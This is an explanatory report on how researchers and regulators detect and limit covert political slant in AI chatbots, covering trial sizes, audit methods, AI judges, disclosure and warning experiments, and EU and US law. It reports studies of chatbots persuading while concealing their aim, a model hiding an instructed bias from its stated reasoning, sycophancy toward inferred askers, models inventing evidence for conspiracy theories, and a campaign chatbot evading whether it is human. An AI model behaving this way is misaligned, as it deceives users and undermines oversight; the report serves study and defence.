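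| True effect | People per group, no baseline | Baseline correlated at 0.8 | Baseline correlated at 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (Kalla's open conversation) | about 120 | 44 | 14 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 565 | 183 |
| 0.034 SD (Kalla's hidden chatbot) | 13,600 | 4,890 | 1,580 |

The 0.94 in the last column comes from *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations. It is the correlation among people who did not talk to an AI. It would probably be lower in a trial lasting months, because people would have more time to change their minds for other reasons.

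If Kalla's 3,160 participants were split equally among three groups, each had about 1,050 people. A trial of that size can reliably detect an effect of about 0.12 SD, or 0.07 SD if it adjusts for a baseline measure that correlates at 0.8 with the outcome. Even 0.07 SD is twice the effect he estimated. Small trials can also produce exaggerated estimates. Without a baseline, an estimate from a trial of this size must reach about 0.085 SD to be significant, so if the true effect were 0.034 SD, every significant positive result would be at least two and a half times too large.

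Measuring an effect on polarisation requires even more participants. If two camps each make up half the sample, detecting that one camp moved 0.1 SD further than the other takes about 6,280 participants per group, four times as many as detecting an average shift of 0.1 SD.

Researchers who can read the conversations may need fewer participants. One possible reading of Kalla's result is that only one user in ten raised the policy, and that those users moved by 0.34 SD. If the two chatbots behave identically until the policy comes up, researchers can fairly limit the comparison to users who raised it. On that reading, they would need about 136 such users per group, and so would recruit 1,360 people per group instead of 13,600. The comparison would also show whether Kalla's tiny average effect came from weak arguments or from arguments that users rarely encountered.

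### What each method catches and misses

Researchers have five main ways to look for hidden influence, and the table shows which of the four questions each can answer.

| Method | Slant | Change | Cause | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired queries that differ in one feature | Yes | No | No | No |
| Removing one instruction at a time | Yes, and its source | No | No | A clue |
| Comparing many outputs | Yes | No | No | No |
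| Classifiers for manipulative language | Partly | No | No | No |
| Long randomised trials | No | Yes | Yes | No |

One version of the paired-query method changes the subject and keeps the request the same. Phan and colleagues built 50 pairs of left- and right-coded topics, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each. An AI judge scored how evenly a model treated the two sides and, separately, how helpful its answers were. The second score is necessary because a model can score well on even treatment just by hedging every answer. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for even treatment and 76% for helpfulness. The best of seven leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47% and 88%.

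This test can raise false alarms because an honest account of two politicians, such as Obama and Reagan, would not treat them identically. It also uses single exchanges, so it misses a lean that develops over a long conversation.

In another version, the question stays the same but the asker's stated identity changes. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That range fell to 14% to 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85% to 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

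These results also cast doubt on tests that don't tell the model who is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel had the models describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 of the most divisive questions, the models predicted 75% of the time that this person wanted the Democratic answer. An audit from a blank account may therefore partly measure how a model responds when it assumes an academic is asking, although what a model writes about its own assumptions is weak evidence of how it works. That possibility is a good reason to test real users' accounts, as the Princeton audit did.

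The Grok audit traced most of a pro-life slant to a single guideline by removing one instruction at a time. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) generalises this method by systematically changing parts of a prompt to find which ones trigger a political lean. The method offers a clue to intent because somebody wrote the instruction, though the writer may not have foreseen its effect. It can't find a lean that comes from training, and it can miss two instructions that each produce the same slant, because removing one leaves the other in place.

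Reading a model's stated reasoning is not a reliable way to detect bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo was told to answer political questions as a member of one party. It mentioned that identity in 18% to 89% of its explanations, depending on the instructions. When it was also told to hide the identity, it never mentioned it, but its answers were still biased.

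A large sample of a model's outputs can reveal a bias that no single output would show. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model edit every post 15 times, using three wordings of the request. Edits of the same post aren't independent evidence, since an odd post can produce 15 odd edits, so the study's statistical model separates the general bias from the effects of particular posts and wordings.

The result still depends on which questions researchers ask. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested 66 models on Swiss politics. They leaned left on a questionnaire about policy in general, but on real referendums they were closest to the centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. If the test had used only progressive proposals, those two models would have looked conservative, when they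 mostly opposed change.

**Classifiers for manipulative language** are programs, now often language models, that label tactics in a text. They can scan far more conversations than people could read. Akbulut and colleagues used one that looks for eight cues, including appeals to fear and false urgency. They checked it against 5,401 human annotations, but only on public policy, so they did not apply it to their finance and health conversations. Such a classifier would probably not flag the road-charge summary, which is slanted only in its choice of facts and contains no threat or false promise.

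Finding a cue is also weak evidence that it worked. In the same study, appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less belief change, and disparaging an outside group with more. The tactics may not have caused these differences. Perhaps the model tried fear mainly on people who were already resisting.

Only long randomised trials both measure how people's views change and show what caused the change. However, they provide little evidence about which sentences had an effect, and they test only a slant that researchers can add or remove. If the comparison group uses a different assistant with its own slant, the trial measures the difference between the two slants instead of the effect of one.

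### A benchmark based on how far people moved

Classifiers would be much more useful if the tactics they label predicted belief change. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then had five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. Some participants talked to a version with a hidden harmful aim, such as selling something or making the user depend on it, some to a version with a hidden aim meant to benefit them, and some to a version with no hidden aim. Some versions also received a profile of the participant.

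Ratings moved by 3.3 points on average, but the median change was near zero and the standard deviation was about 22. The typical participant's rating therefore barely changed, while some ratings moved a long way in either direction.

Shen and colleagues then scored the transcripts using four published frameworks for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Most of the scores had almost no correlation with how much people's views changed. The only significant correlation was for a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5. It was 0.137, which means the rating accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

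Tactic labels fail here for several possible reasons. People can notice a tactic and reject it, and a chatbot can steer them through its choice of facts without using any tactic on the list. People's ratings also vary from one moment to the next, and the measure counts that variation as a shift. But random variation can't fully explain the failure, because four language models did better when they predicted each person's final rating directly. Their predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's profile made little consistent difference.

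The comparison isn't entirely even, because the models also had each person's first rating, and people who start near the end of a scale have more room to move back. The models also had the participant's side of the conversation, so they may have relied on remarks like "I hadn't thought of that" instead of the chatbot's arguments.

The correlations also overstate how useful the predictions are. GPT-4o did best, with a typical error of 20 points, but guessing the average shift for everyone would give an error of about 22. Llama 3.1, with an error of 21.9, was hardly better than that guess. It also predicted an average shift of 6.1 points, so a monitor built on it would have reported nearly twice the real change. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may predict better.

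Even a perfect score on this benchmark would show only that a model can identify changes in people's views, not what caused them, because nobody knows how far a particular person would have moved after a different conversation. The benchmark also covers only single sessions, and a slant spread over months would leave less evidence in each transcript.

### Slanted compared with what?

Judging whether an answer leans left or right requires a neutral point, and researchers don't agree on one. Phan and colleagues trained a model to write answers halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, both written by AI. If one example is more extreme than the other, the halfway point shifts, and the model learns to treat the shifted point as balanced.

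In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) use readers' approval to define a neutral baseline. They call an answer neutral if the two sides of an issue approve of it equally and no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. Answers that gave each side one short paragraph came closest to this definition most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. Their approval was less than 10% below that of answers that took the reader's side. The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama got more approval from liberals, while Grok's lean varied by issue.

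Anyone can test this definition, but it fits covert persuasion poorly because both sides may approve of an answer without noticing its slant, as with the half-sentence about low-paid drivers. On a factual question, an answer could also win equal approval by leaving out a truth that one side dislikes. That is a good reason to limit the definition to disputes about values, as Stray and colleagues do.

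*DeliberationBench* (2026) evaluates how AI changes people's opinions rather than the text it produces. Its standard is how opinions changed in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discussed policies with each other in an organised setting. The study compared those changes with the changes among 4,088 Americans who discussed 65 policy questions with language models. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the study found no evidence that the AI conversations did. By this standard, some influence is acceptable, provided it changes opinions in much the same way as a good discussion would. Someone who distrusts the organisers of such polls would not accept the standard.

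*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that AI systems can only approximate neutrality, and proposes eight ways to do so. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system and some to all the AI systems in use. Neutrality across all systems needs to be tested separately from polarisation, because two assistants with opposite political leans would be balanced overall but could still push two groups of users further apart.

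Researchers can partly avoid the dispute by comparing two versions of the same answer, such as one written with a guideline and one without it. This comparison shows how much the guideline changed the answer, but not which version was fairer.

### AI judges, false alarms and private conversations

Most large audits rely on AI judges to score slant, and the judges may be slanted too. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judge models chosen for their different political leanings. Their scores agreed closely, but they did not place a deliberately balanced answer at the centre of the scale. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since models trained on similar text can share the same bias. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared three AI judges with three human raters on 100 answers and found a correlation of 0.63 between the two groups'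 average scores. The comparison used answers on which the AI judges agreed least, so the correlation may be higher for ordinary answers.

Some audits check for this problem. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used judges from China, the EU and the US and took the majority verdict. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which audited answers about international conflicts, repeated its scoring with a second judge and with the countries' names hidden, and its main conclusions held. Hiding names is a particularly good check because it removes the information a biased judge would use, but it is harder when the argument itself reveals the side.

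Judges can also find slant where there is none, and *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) warns that noisy text can cause this. Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if slanted answers are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of slanted answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and one answer in 100 is slanted. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 80 of the 100 slanted ones and 495 of the rest, so only about 14% of its alarms are correct. Testing many topics also produces false alarms, since an auditor who checks 20 topics at the 5% significance level should expect about one even if the chatbot has no lean.

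Outside researchers rarely have access to the conversations that would settle these doubts. Grok's public replies on X are an exception, and *Asking Grok* (2026) analysed 169,137 of them with the posts that prompted them. But most of the users it studied had asked Grok only once, so the data are of little use for studying repeated influence, and people may ask different things in private. Volunteers can share their own histories, though they may not be typical users. People tell chatbots about their health, families and politics, which is a good reason to keep other conversations closed to researchers.

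The companies have both the conversations and the users. Shen and colleagues cite more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT. The largest sample in the table above, two groups of 13,600, would be about one in 26,000 of them. OpenAI could easily find enough people to compare two versions of its model, but it would still have to ask them about their political views and get their consent to an experiment on those views.

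## Warnings, disclosure and law

Depending on its content, a notice beside a slanted answer might help someone who is reading the answer today, which a trial with thousands of participants can't do. Experiments suggest that people resist a chatbot much more when they learn that it may be trying to persuade them than when they learn only that it is an AI.

### Labels that identify the AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some saw it labelled as written by an expert AI model, some saw it labelled as written by a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, to how accurate people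 thought the message was, or to whether they would share it.

More than 90% of the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, points out that the researchers chose less polarising issues and that attitudes to AI may have changed since they collected their data in 2024.

Earlier studies of labels had mixed results, partly because they measured different things. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still move towards its conclusion.

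Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The model had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. The researchers chose policies on which the large UK study had found strong effects.

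| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Every participant talked to a persuasive chatbot, so some of each group's shift might have happened without persuasion. The differences between the groups are more reliable because the researchers assigned the notices at random. After statistical adjustment, the AI label changed the shift by less than a tenth of a point, and the trial ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points. The fuller disclosure reduced the shift by almost 7 points.

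The label probably failed because it gave participants no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. A label could have more effect on a forum where readers mistake an AI account for a neighbour, but this trial did not test that.

### Disclosing the aim

The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. People who saw it were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also stayed slightly longer, so the smaller shift was not due to people leaving early. (Participants had to complete at least two exchanges, whereas a voter could ignore a campaign's chatbot altogether.)

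Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the disclosure only as a whole, so it is less clear which part of it worked. They had told everyone that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who saw no notice had a strong hint about the chatbot's aim. Much of the suspicion may have come from reading that the chatbot had been ordered to conceal its goal, in which case a plain statement such as "This chatbot supports the road charge" would protect people less.

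Disclosure had much less effect in the bookselling experiment described earlier than in the UK trial, perhaps because the shoppers had no firm preferences to defend, while people in the UK trial were discussing policies and could look for objections. Disclosure may work best when people already have preferences or arguments to draw on.

### Warnings that a chatbot may be biased

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general warning that could apply to any chatbot. Participants read that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%, but the average reduction was only about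 2 points out of 100.

In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this added no detectable protection. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI. If these results hold up (the paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in September 2026), a school or library could protect people with a warning even if it didn't know a chatbot's instructions.

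*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a warning about partisan bias on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then argued for the economists' view, with instructions to remain truthful.

Before talking to the chatbot, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the party they opposed. The strongest version included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. It cut persuasion by 28%, compared with 23% for the version without the photograph. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% with no warning to 22% with the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, so they were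 not simply ignoring the chatbot.

In this case the warning weakened the effect of what most economists would call a correction. A warning can make people more resistant to persuasion without making them better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The strongest version of the warning also slightly reduced trust in chatbots generally and made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

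Warnings can also weaken depolarisation. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against most people's starting views, as a depolarising chatbot would. Suppose such a chatbot moves each camp in the divided town 8 points towards the middle, narrowing the gap from 40 points to 24. If a warning halved those shifts, the gap would narrow only to 32.

The same warning might also reduce the effect of a chatbot that increases polarisation, but neither study tested a chatbot that reinforced people's views. People in the earlier experiments saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased, so they might assume that a warning about bias applied to some other chatbot. Partisan warnings might also teach each side to distrust assistants that seem to favour the other. People may then choose assistants that suit their own side, and using separate assistants can increase polarisation.

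### Why similar warnings failed in the writing experiments

Warnings about bias barely reduced the attitude shift in the autocomplete experiments, perhaps partly because of their wording. They may have led people to look for false statements, whereas Orchinik and Rand's gave people a reason to ask what the AI was leaving out.

A warning doesn't have to name the direction of the bias, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning worked about as well as their specific one. But they also told one group about a bias that had no political direction and that AI companies try to correct. That message reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan warnings did. It may have reassured people as much as it warned them.

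The task may matter more than the wording of the warning. Someone in a conversation can object to a suspicious claim, but someone writing a letter in favour of the road charge wants arguments for it and has little reason to object to a useful sentence, even if they distrust the assistant. If part of the shift comes from having written in favour of the charge, distrust of the assistant won't remove that part. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving Orchinik and Rand's exact warning to people who then write with a biased autocomplete system.

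### A lean that nobody intended

A company with no aim has none to disclose, and a company that has one may be unwilling to disclose it voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the fuller disclosure made people judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. A campaign that admits its aim therefore loses persuasive power and some goodwill that it would have kept by saying nothing. Because a campaign could also describe its aim misleadingly, the researchers argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

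Compulsory disclosure would not reveal a latent bias. If a model favours road charges because of patterns in its training text, its maker can truthfully state that it did not instruct the model to favour them. That statement could make things worse by persuading users that the answers are neutral.

A company could instead publish the lean it has measured, for example, "In tests, this assistant's transport answers favoured road charges." This would require auditing each topic against a defensible neutral point. A general warning is much cheaper and also covers unintended lean, because people can allow for one-sided emphasis whatever its cause. However, they would have to remember the warning when they later asked about a topic such as parking permits. In the trials, the warning came just before a single conversation, and its effect may fade once people have seen it many times.

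### Instructions to be accurate

A developer can also change what the model writes, which protects people who never read warnings. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows how far their belief moved on a 100-point scale in the first three experiments.

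| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The standard safeguards made little difference, but the accuracy instruction weakened the case for conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left the case against them roughly as strong. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it still argued for the theory, but its effect was about 64% of the standard model's. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about four points of the seven-point drop, and the model switching sides accounts for about three.

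In the fourth experiment, the researchers explicitly allowed newer models to invent evidence, and the results varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build this restraint into a model, but in early 2026 some leading models lacked it.

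Accuracy is a weaker protection against slant. Costello and colleagues found that even the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations raised belief, by about 5 points when the model was told to be accurate and by about 11 when it was not. The model could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. An instruction to be accurate would not change the road-charge summary, because every sentence in it is true.

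Persuasion through selective emphasis would also be harder to correct afterwards. When another chatbot rebutted the false claims from the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory fell below its starting level. But a summary that gives the cost to low-paid drivers only half a sentence contains no false claim to rebut.

Nearly all the conspiracy theories in these experiments were false, so a model that avoided false overall impressions as well as false statements would argue against them. There is no equivalent correct position on a road charge, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what is fair. Developers have turned to rules about even-handedness on such questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published theirs, along with tests of their own models.

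These rules address framing better than an instruction to be accurate does, because a model can break them without writing anything false. But a company that tests its own model chooses the questions and the standard, and independent tests can produce worse results, as with the paired political topics described earlier.

Governments can also press companies to be neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a US executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government and a December 2025 Reuters report that the government would require AI vendors to measure political bias in the products they sell it. Such a requirement could expose a latent bias that no company would otherwise look for. It also gives a government influence over what counts as biased, which is a reason to have someone independent measure it.

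### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), is narrow. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator, sets out conditions that must all hold. With the details from the Act itself, they are:

- Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
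- The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The system must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and so cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A company that secretly instructs a chatbot to build support for a road charge might meet the condition about techniques. It would be much harder to show that residents made a different decision because of the chatbot, and harder still to show significant harm. A resident whose support rises from 50 to 56 may not have decided anything. If that resident later votes for the charge, many people would still see the result as ordinary politics, but a lawyer could argue that covertly swinging a referendum harms the whole town.

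Whether the ban covers an unintended slant depends on how the Act is interpreted. The word "purposefully" suggests it doesn't. But the Act refers to the objective *or* the effect, and the Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, interprets the ban as applying even without an intention to manipulate. Someone could also argue that a slant too slight to notice works subliminally.

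That argument seems stretched when the reader can see every word of the summary. Even if a court accepted it, the harm condition would probably still exclude a slant of a few points. The ban became enforceable in August 2025, and in early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under it.

### Transparency duties under Article 50

The AI Act's transparency duties in Article 50 don't depend on harm. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, gives 2 August 2026 as the date they began to apply. They affect covert persuasion in three main ways:

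- Providers of systems meant to interact directly with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
- Organisations that publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

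In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) prepared guidelines on these duties. The guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. The Commission lets chatbot providers choose how to inform users, taking the guidelines into account.

All these duties concern the source of a text. They could help against an AI account that poses as a neighbour, because its readers don't know the source. They do much less for someone who asks a chatbot about parking permits. That person already knows the chatbot is an AI, but doesn't know which way its answers lean. The UK trial suggests that reminding them that it is an AI would have almost no effect.

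Edited posts are a harder case. AI News reports that the guidelines exclude standard editing, as well as assistive functions that leave the original input intact. A tool that corrects a resident's spelling would fall outside the duties, but one that turns "might help with the air" into an enthusiastic slogan arguably does more than standard editing. Even if the law required a machine-readable mark on that post, neighbours would not learn from it that the tool had made the author sound more certain.

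Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest following the EU's separate regulation on political advertising instead. It requires advertisers to identify political adverts and name their sponsors. If advertisers use personal data to target someone, they must also explain the main reasons for doing so. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but a similar rule could require a campaign to disclose who runs its chatbot and what position the chatbot is instructed to promote. This would help with deliberate persuasion but would miss a latent bias.

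### Systemic risks and small slants

The AI Act also treats systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk and places stricter duties on them. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that this would not cover the tools they studied, because nobody built a post editor or Grok's explanation button for that purpose. They also doubt that the Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models would apply. Those duties cover systemic risks such as large-scale disinformation, and a slightly slanted edit need not contain anything false.

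The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) offers a better route because it covers effects on society and doesn't require intent. Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from the "design or functioning" of their services, including their algorithms. They must do this at least once a year, and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

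These risks include harm to fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression and information, and "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (quoted in European Commission, 2024). Platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

Tsirtsis and colleagues think small slants probably fall outside these duties too. Nobody has shown that biased editing harms civic discourse or changes votes, and they doubt that judges would treat a slanted but truthful edit as a systemic risk. The strongest argument against their view depends on the word "foreseeable". If a platform knows that its editing tool favours one side and that millions of people use it, it could foresee some effect on public debate without proof that votes have changed.

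That reading seems a reasonable argument for assessing the risk, but a weaker one for forcing a platform to redesign the tool. If the likely effect is a fraction of a point, a platform could argue that a small measure, such as publishing its test results, is proportionate. The duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so a smaller chatbot service could give the same slanted answers without having to assess the risk.

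Enforcement is a further weakness. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* explains that the system relies on platforms assessing themselves, with input from researchers and others. It describes the results in recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland as sobering. A platform is unlikely to report a slant it has never measured, but the law also gives approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, which could help them find a slant the platform missed.

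### AI texts to American voters

CBS News reports that most US states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with AI. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, said his campaign tells them this at the start of each conversation. But in a demonstration for CBS News, a chatbot for a mock Trump campaign introduced itself as "an Agent". When asked whether it was a campaign worker, it replied that it was a digital assistant.

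A disclosure rule would make more difference here than on a chatbot's own website, because voters can easily mistake an AI's text message for a volunteer's. The rule might do little to reduce the message's influence, since voters can already see which candidate it supports, but it would matter more for privacy. Parsi's campaign received every conversation, with a score for how closely the voter agreed with the campaign, and someone who thinks they are texting with a volunteer may not expect that. Telling voters only that they are texting with AI would not tell them about the score.
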